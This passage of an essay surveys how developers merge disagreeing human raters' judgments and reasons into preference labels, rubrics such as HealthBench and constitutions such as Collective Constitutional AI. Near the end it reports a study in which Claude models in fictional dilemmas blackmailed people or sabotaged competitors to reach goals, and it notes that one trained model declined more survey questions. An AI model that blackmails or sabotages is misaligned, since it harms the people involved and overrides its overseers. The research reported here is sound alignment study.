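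Ordinary models did worse than guessing even when trained on all labels, but their scores are more informative than this suggests. If a larger gap between scores had counted as the sign of disagreement, NVIDIA's model would have reached 0.600, close to the best result on MultiPref. This is probably because responses have to differ noticeably before people strongly disagree about them. The distributional models had the advantage of predicting disagreement directly, but they were only moderately good at it. They also predict only how divided raters will be and don't explain why.

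A personalized reward model takes the rater, or a description of the rater, as an additional input, so it can score a long response high for one person and low for another. Zhang and colleagues note that earlier work on such models relied on simulated disagreements, whose features and frequencies the researchers had chosen, but real raters disagree in less regular ways.

### Can a model predict disagreement by reasoning?

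A developer with only one judgment per pair might ask a language model to consider the different reasons people could have for their judgments and estimate how those judgments would split. In *Can Reasoning Help Large Language Models Capture Human Annotator Disagreement?*, Ni, Fan and colleagues (2025) tested this on a hate speech dataset, three versions of an emotion dataset, and HelpSteer2. They compared ordinary chatbots, the same chatbots told to reason step by step, and DeepSeek-R1 models, which had learned to reason at length from problems with checkable answers.

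On items that sharply divided annotators, step-by-step reasoning helped ordinary chatbots in 70% of comparisons. The DeepSeek-R1 models beat ordinary chatbots in only 18%. In a sample of outputs, Ni and colleagues found that the R1 models' reasoning usually relied on the assumption that everyone would apply the guidelines in the same way, while the ordinary chatbots' reasoning took into account people with different backgrounds.

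The table shows the average error in the predicted share of raters on divided HelpSteer2 pairs, without examples in the prompt.

| Method | Average over model sizes | Best model |
|---|---|---|
| No reasoning | 0.272 | 0.240 |
| Step-by-step reasoning | 0.202 | 0.180 |
| DeepSeek-R1 models | 0.240 | 0.206 |

Always answering 50% would have beaten all of them. The minority's share was between one third and one half on every divided pair, so that answer would have been off by at most 0.17. Two small models trained on human labels had errors of 0.094 and 0.109, but on a random sample of HelpSteer2 their predictions had almost no correlation with how much raters disagreed. They may have learned to guess near the middle. Much stronger language models have appeared since, so the scores are probably out of date. A new test should still include the constant guess as a baseline.

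### Are the ratings real preferences?

Preference projects rarely show a rater the same item twice, but *Position* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026) uses two datasets to partially check whether raters are consistent. In PRISM, where people scored chatbot responses, one person rated the same reply to "Hello" at 10, 50 and 100 out of 100. In PluriHarms, where 100 people rated how harmful prompts were, one person gave 100 to a request for help in overriding a reactor's safety systems and 0 to a reworded version. Across three pairs of equivalent prompts, 16.7% of raters' paired scores differed by more than 30 points.

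The more consistent half of PluriHarms raters also gave harm scores about 13 points higher than the rest, and removing the inconsistent raters changed the majority's verdict on 18.6% of prompts. Ghafouri and colleagues conclude that this noise doesn't average out. The scale may explain part of the difference in scores, since someone who rates nearly everything close to 100 has little room to be inconsistent.

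Raters can be perfectly consistent on repeated items and still interpret the criteria differently. One may take "helpful" to mean informative, while another takes it to mean emotionally supportive. A written justification is one of the few records that would reveal this difference.

The way a question is asked can also create a preference. In *Hidden Consensus*, Chua, Lee and colleagues (2026) let 20 Malaysian participants accept or reject each of three responses separately and explain each decision. Three participants judged the responses to each of 107 prompts. On 79% of the prompts, a majority accepted more than one response, so choosing a single winner would discard a response that most of the judges accepted.

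That figure isn't evidence that participants agreed on which responses were acceptable. They accepted 65% of all responses, and accepting responses at random at that rate would still have given about 80% of prompts more than one majority-approved response. A better argument against forced choice is that participants accepted more than one response in 70% of their individual judgments. Their explanations also show that a single winner can hide support for other responses. On a question about expressing solidarity with Gaza at work, all three participants accepted a pragmatic response, and two also accepted one that weighed moral principle against career obligations.

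### Which assumptions carry over from medical imaging?

Methods for merging medical outlines rely on assumptions that may not hold for written justifications, depending on whether a justification concerns facts, style or values.

| Assumption | Factual reasons | Stylistic reasons | Value-laden reasons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shared grid | Partly, if raters refer to the same claim | Partly, with a list of attributes | Poorly, because priorities matter |
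| One true answer | Usually | Only if guidelines set one | Only if a policy sets one |
| Independent errors | Doubtful | Doubtful, because raters share tastes | Doubtful, because raters share backgrounds |
| Repeat annotators | Useful, but data are thin | Useful, but data are thin | Data are thin and views may be unstable |

**Shared grid.** Factual reasons can be compared claim by claim, much as outlines are compared pixel by pixel, because two raters who dispute a date are referring to the same words in the response. Stylistic reasons can be compared using a shared list of attributes, as the dermatologists' reasons were. HelpSteer3's rating form, for example, has boxes for repetition and irrelevant information. But the same attribute can count for or against a response, as when one rater praises its detail and another calls it wordy. A list of principles works even less well for value-laden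 reasons. All the raters of the response to the tired user might mention accuracy, referral and reassurance, and still disagree about which matters most.

Most factual disputes have one true answer, though the question may be ambiguous. In an example from Chua and colleagues, Malaysia's date of independence can be 1957, when Malaya became independent, or 1963, when Malaysia was formed. Questions of style have a right answer only if the project supplies one. HelpSteer's guidelines, for example, tell raters to slightly prefer the shorter of two otherwise equal responses. STAPLE, which estimates each expert's reliability, would then measure how well raters follow that instruction. A policy can settle a question of values in the same way, but the answer then comes from the policy and isn't a fact the raters discovered.

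The errors of HelpSteer3's raters may not be independent. The raters could use a search engine, so one popular but mistaken web page could mislead several of them. A shared leaning on style or values isn't an error, but it can make a preference look more universal than it is. About 85% of the raters for HelpSteer3's general questions were in the United States, Britain or Canada, so if they agree on a question of values, their common background may be the reason.

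HelpSteer3 has too few judgments per rater to estimate reliability well. Its more than 6,400 raters judged an average of about 20 to 30 released pairs each, with three to five raters per pair. By comparison, CAPO used 250 to 300 examples per person, and the radiologists who drew the chest X-ray boxes marked an average of about 2,600 training images each.

When raters justify a preference with a factual claim, the developer can still use voting or truth estimation, but checking the claim is better. If a justification names a specific error, someone can verify it, and one correct report should outweigh any number of raters who missed the error. The developer can therefore collect every reported error, as the union rule would, and discard the reports that turn out to be wrong.

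Soft training works well when raters' reasons are stylistic. If two thirds of raters want more detail and one third want less, those proportions are a fair summary of their preferences as long as the developer keeps the two reasons separate. The chatbot can then give detailed answers by default and shorter ones when a user asks.

When raters' reasons reflect their values, only modelling each rater separately avoids both assuming one right answer and averaging incompatible priorities. Most projects lack the data for this, so they may have to settle for keeping each rater's choice and reasons together and comparing the complete records.

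### One target or several

Merging ratings into a single training target reduces random error and helps a chatbot behave consistently. If it copied a different rater each time, it might refuse a request one day and grant it the next. Ghafouri and colleagues accept that combining ratings is reasonable when raters understand the criterion in the same way, hold stable views and answer through an interface that doesn't distort them. Choices between a clearly good and a clearly bad response often meet these conditions.

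NVIDIA's results are also encouraging. The best reward model trained on the filtered HelpSteer2 data ranked first among more than 140 on RewardBench in October 2024. However, RewardBench counts only one choice per pair as correct, so it can't measure what is lost by filtering out dissent. The 2024 paper doesn't compare filtered with unfiltered data.

Even a distributional reward model needs a rule for turning opinions into a decision, and the rule can change the result. Suppose three people give response A scores of 4, 4 and 4, and response B scores of 5, 5 and 1. A majority vote would choose B, but averaging the scores would choose A. A method that protects the worst-served person, as MaxMin-RLHF does for groups, would also choose A. According to Chua and colleagues, *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values* (Ali, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) showed that the mix of raters, the rating scale and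 the treatment of disagreement can also change how the trained model behaves.

Zhang and colleagues object that reward models trained on a majority label push a chatbot towards one perspective as firmly when raters are divided as when they agree. Language models that judge other models' responses have a similar problem. The one Zhang and colleagues tested picked a winner in 74% of the MultiPref pairs that divided raters and 73% of those on which raters agreed. Xu and colleagues object on moral grounds that preserving human variation is an end in itself, whether or not it improves a model's performance.

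They also suggest a compromise based on courts, which issue one binding ruling but publish the dissenting opinions. A preference project could likewise train on a single choice while storing every rater's score and justification. In the example with scores of −3, 1, 1 and 2, a developer could read why one rater objected so strongly, check the reported error and reverse the label.

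## Merging many people's reasons into rubrics and principles

A project can also draft a single text from many people's reasons and ask people to endorse it. The text may be a rubric (written criteria for grading responses) or a constitution (principles for a model to follow). Drafting is more flexible than voting on masks because a new sentence can combine reasons in a way no contributor thought of. But a reason that only a few people hold can drop out at several stages, often with no trace in the final text.

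### HealthBench

HealthBench, which OpenAI released in 2025, grades chatbots' answers to health questions against criteria that physicians wrote. Each criterion is worth between −10 and 10 points. OpenAI also kept a smaller set of 34 consensus criteria that physicians had agreed on, and asked physicians to judge whether responses met them. *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (Borgohain and Mariathas, 2026) analyses 60,896 of these judgments, which 186 physicians made on 29,511 pairs of one response and one criterion.

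Physicians disagreed about whether the response met the criterion in 22.5% of cases. They answered "met" 77% of the time, so two physicians answering at random at that rate would disagree in 35% of cases (2 × 0.77 × 0.23). Agreement beyond chance (kappa) was therefore a little under 0.4, even though physicians supported the criteria. Borgohain and Mariathas also quote agreement between physicians of 55% to 75%. Those figures appear to be macro F1 scores, which are lower than simple agreement because they give the rarer "not met" verdicts equal weight. Simple agreement was between 70% and 81% in every topic.

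Differences in strictness between physicians accounted for only 2.4% of the variation in verdicts, so estimating each physician's reliability, as STAPLE does for outlines, would remove little of the disagreement. The choice of criterion accounted for 15.8%. Borgohain and Mariathas attribute the other 81.8% to noise specific to each case, but their model has no term for the response, so this remainder includes differences in answer quality that both physicians recognised. For yes-or-no verdicts, the variance within a pair is half the chance that the two differ. Disagreement therefore makes up about 0.11 of the total variance of 0.18, or roughly 60%.

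A separate group of physicians had classified some of the questions by type of uncertainty, and these classifications predicted disagreement better than most other features did.

| Uncertainty in the question | Cases | Physicians disagreed |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2,730 | 13.2% |
| Only genuine medical ambiguity | 2,376 | 13.4% |
| Missing context or unclear wording | 3,420 | 28.0% |

Medical ambiguity made no difference, possibly because physicians who would choose different treatments can still agree that an answer should admit the evidence is unsettled. But when a question leaves out the patient's age or symptoms, each physician may imagine a different patient. Borgohain and Mariathas conclude that supplying the missing information could reduce disagreement. Nobody tested this by adding the details and asking physicians to judge the same cases again. The type of uncertainty also explained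 only about 3% of the variation in disagreement.

The consensus set excludes some dissent before grading starts. If only a few specialists think a criterion matters, it doesn't enter the set, so later verdicts can't reveal their concern. Grading can hide more dissent, because in 94% of cases only two physicians gave a verdict. When those two disagree, there is no majority, and any rule that turns their disagreement into "met" or "not met" discards one physician's judgment.

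### Collective Constitutional AI

Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, and the Collective Intelligence Project, a research organisation, collected principles from the public. Huang, Liao and colleagues (2024), in *Collective Constitutional AI*, describe the process:

1. A sample of 1,002 US adults, roughly representative by age, gender, income and region, voted "agree", "disagree" or "pass" on rules for a chatbot. All of them had already heard of generative AI. After voting on about 30 statements, they could add their own. They contributed 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes.
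2. The researchers removed statements that were duplicates, offensive, unclear or irrelevant, which left 275.
3. An algorithm sorted participants with similar votes into two opinion groups, of 708 and 386 people. (These add up to more than 1,002, which the paper doesn't explain.)
4. The researchers ranked the statements by "group-aware consensus" and kept those at the top.
5. They merged similar statements by hand and reworded them as instructions, such as "Choose the response that is most respectful". The result was a constitution of 75 principles.

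Group-aware consensus multiplies the estimated shares of two groups that agree with a statement. The cut-off was 0.723, so a statement with equal support in both groups needed about 85% agreement in each. The examples below are invented.

| Larger group agrees | Smaller group agrees | All participants agree | Group-aware consensus | Kept? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 50% | 82% | 0.50 | No |
| 70% | 100% | 81% | 0.70 | No |
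| 90% | 90% | 90% | 0.81 | Yes |

In the first example, the smaller group blocks a rule that a simple majority would have imposed on it. This protection is limited, since in the second example the smaller group can't secure a rule that all its members support. In the third, 10% of people object but have no effect, because the objectors are spread across both groups. *Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) describes the process as a kind of majority rule, which is too harsh where the two groups disagree but a fair description of what happens to a minority that the clustering doesn't detect.

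Huang and colleagues chose the cut-off so that the public constitution would contain 95 distinct ideas, the same number as Anthropic's own, which made the two easier to compare. They did not base it on how much support a principle ought to have, and a longer Anthropic constitution would have let in more public statements.

Two of the statements that failed for lack of consensus contradicted each other. One put the common good above individual preferences or rights, and the other put individual liberty above collective welfare. The final constitution includes principles on encouraging the common good and respecting human autonomy, but no guidance on what the model should do when they conflict. The public's disagreement about priorities is therefore missing from the constitution, and Huang and colleagues acknowledge that they left such trade-offs to the model.

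They then trained one model on the public constitution and another on Anthropic's, keeping the rest of the training the same. Both used Constitutional AI, a method in which a language model chooses between responses based on written principles, and its choices replace many of the human preference labels.

The two models did equally well on tests of general knowledge and mathematics, and people found them about equally helpful. The public model showed less social bias in all nine categories tested, with a comparatively large improvement for disability, which its constitution mentions explicitly. The model based on Anthropic's constitution had a small advantage in harmlessness of 22 Elo points, which means that raters would prefer it about 53% of the time in head-to-head comparisons.

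A constitution from a representative sample didn't make the model's opinions more representative. On survey questions, the public model matched Americans' answers less well across the political spectrum, by 2 to 3 percentage points. Huang and colleagues think this is because its principles on impartiality led it to decline more questions. The study can't show whether group-aware consensus helped, because no model was trained on public statements selected in another way. The researchers also didn't measure how closely either model followed its principles.

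### A mediator that drafts and revises

Participants in Collective Constitutional AI voted on rules and didn't have to explain why they wanted them. Tessler, Bakker and colleagues (2024), in *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation*, started from fuller opinions. They asked small groups of people in the UK, usually five at a time, to write a paragraph each on questions such as whether to lower the voting age to 16. Most people gave a position and a justification. An AI mediator, which the researchers call the Habermas Machine after the philosopher Jürgen Habermas, then combined the paragraphs:

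1. A language model drafts several possible group statements.
2. A personalized reward model predicts how each member would rank the drafts. The system combines these rankings in a simulated election to choose which drafts to show.
3. The members rank those drafts themselves and write critiques of the winner.
4. The mediator uses the critiques to draft new statements, and the members rank them again. They then choose between the original winner and the revised one.

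Participants preferred the AI's statement to a human mediator's 56% of the time. The human mediators were other participants with brief training and a bonus for winning, so the result is weak evidence about professionals. Participants also preferred the revised statement to the original in 64% to 68% of cases, and in a further experiment they ranked revisions higher when the mediator had seen their critiques.

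Tessler and colleagues measured agreement as the difference between the shares of a group on each side of a question, so a group split four to one scores 60 percentage points (80 − 20). Scores rose by about 8 points on average after mediation. In a group of five, one person changing sides moves the score by up to 40 points, so the average rise is equivalent to one person joining the majority in one of every five discussions. Agreement didn't change in groups that only read one another's opinions, but it rose in discussions where a human mediator's statement had won. The benefit may therefore come from a good joint statement rather than from using AI.

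To measure minorities' influence, the researchers converted each text into a list of numbers and measured where it fell on a line between "agree" and "disagree". They then estimated how much weight each side's opinions had in the group statement. Minorities made up 29% of their groups on average, and their opinions had a weight of 0.29 in the first statement and 0.36 in the revised one. Critiques therefore gave minorities slightly more influence than their share of the group.

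This weight measures only a statement's overall position. A vague statement halfway between the two sides could score well without including anybody's reasons. Outside readers who judged the statements directly found no significant difference between the AI and the human mediators in whether the minority view was included. People's opinions also moved towards the majority more often than away from it. The majority side grew in 29% to 32% of discussions and the minority side in 20% to 26%.

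*Habermas Machine*, a summary of the research on the forum LessWrong, describes one discussion in which five people considered compulsory voting. The winning statement opposed fines for not voting and proposed other ways to raise turnout, which no participant had suggested. Four of the five ended up opposing fines. The fifth stopped taking part after the first round and still disagreed at the end. As with a majority mask that no radiologist drew, nobody had proposed this combination, but the statement, unlike the mask, went back to the participants, who could reject it.

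However, they could choose only from the drafts they were shown. *Can AI mediation improve democratic deliberation* notes that the mediator has no special mechanism to make its drafts represent different views. If every draft omits an objection, voting can't restore it, although a critique might. The essay also warns that seeking endorsement from very large groups could produce short, bland statements.

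One proposal is to divide 1,000 people into 100 tables of ten, find common ground at each table, and then merge the results in stages. People could check the process by inspecting the statements at every stage. But if one person at each table shares an objection, it would have only one supporter at each table and could be left out of all 100 drafts. Seating those 100 people together would instead create ten tables where everyone shares the objection.

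*Towards Automating Deliberation* criticises the mediator's design for valuing agreement too highly. Tessler and colleagues point out that a group statement can describe several views, and that people may endorse it as a fair account of their disagreement. This is a reasonable defence of what the mediator can do, but the researchers trained it to maximise endorsement, which doesn't require it to report unresolved objections.

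### Does the form of the merged reasons matter?

The three procedures produce different kinds of text. HealthBench's criteria lead to yes-or-no verdicts, the public constitution consists of short instructions, and the mediator writes a paragraph that can include arguments. Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) provide evidence in *Teaching Claude Why* that such differences could affect a trained model. They tested Claude models on fictional dilemmas in which the model could blackmail someone or sabotage a competitor to achieve its goal.

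Training Claude Sonnet 4 on about 10,000 examples of an AI behaving well in similar dilemmas reduced misbehaviour only from 22% to 15%. The researchers then generated new examples with instructions that encouraged the AI to discuss its values, and removed the instructions before training. The AI behaved well in both the old and new examples, but it explained why more often in the new ones. Training on the best set of new examples reduced misbehaviour to about 3%.

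The quality of the explanations mattered too. In another dataset, the AI advised people who faced ethical dilemmas. The trained model misbehaved about 1% of the time when Claude had rewritten each answer to fit its constitution as a final step, and 19% of the time without that step. In another experiment, training on documents about the constitution and stories about well-behaved AIs reduced blackmail from 65% to 19%.

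A principle such as "Choose the response that is most respectful" states a preference without a reason, like the examples that showed only good behaviour. If the results carry over, a developer who reduces people's reasons to a list of short rules may lose some of what makes training effective. *C3AI* (2025) cites earlier research in which a few general principles made an assistant relatively harmless, but specific ones gave finer control over its behaviour. Drafters who want wide agreement will still tend towards general wording, because more people will accept "be fair" than any particular account of fairness.

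Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, warns that alignment training often generalizes poorly and that attempts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. Kutasov and colleagues found the same when they trained on cases that closely resembled their test, although training on their advice data and constitution documents generalized better. Neither source compares ways of merging disagreeing people's reasons. A language model wrote the explanations in *Teaching Claude Why* to fit one company's constitution, so there were no opposing human views to merge.

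### Keeping dissent visible

Some disagreements disappear when a criterion states its conditions. Suppose one physician thinks an answer about a fever should recommend urgent care, while another thinks advice on rest and fluids is enough. The first may be picturing a newborn and the second a healthy adult. Both could endorse a criterion that keeps their reasons and makes clear when each applies: "If the patient's age is missing, the answer asks for it. If the patient is under three months old, it recommends urgent care."

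Conditions help most when the disagreement comes from missing context. But graders must then decide whether a response has asked for enough information, and they may disagree about that too. HealthBench's physicians disagreed most often about seeking context, at a rate of 30%. Conditions also can't help when two physicians would treat the same adult differently, so the project has to choose one view or keep both.

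One way to keep both is to weight them. Huang and colleagues considered keeping every public statement and using each in training in proportion to its group-aware consensus, the written equivalent of a soft rationale, but they didn't try it. The statements on liberty and the common good would both have stayed, with less influence than the popular ones. But they would have pulled the model in opposite directions, and it couldn't have learned from the weights alone when one should prevail over the other.

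Recording dissent preserves the objection itself. Each criterion or principle could include a note on how many people opposed it and why, and a mediator's statement could list the critiques it didn't resolve. Huang and colleagues published their anonymised votes, so anyone can see which statements failed and which opinion groups opposed them, but the model trained on the final constitution had no access to that information.

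A developer could include the dissent in the training data by writing documents that explain both a principle and the main objection to it, similar to the documents about Claude's constitution. Nobody appears to have tested this with real disagreements. The documents would have to make clear which view the model should follow, or the model might learn to ignore a principle because an objection to it was recorded.
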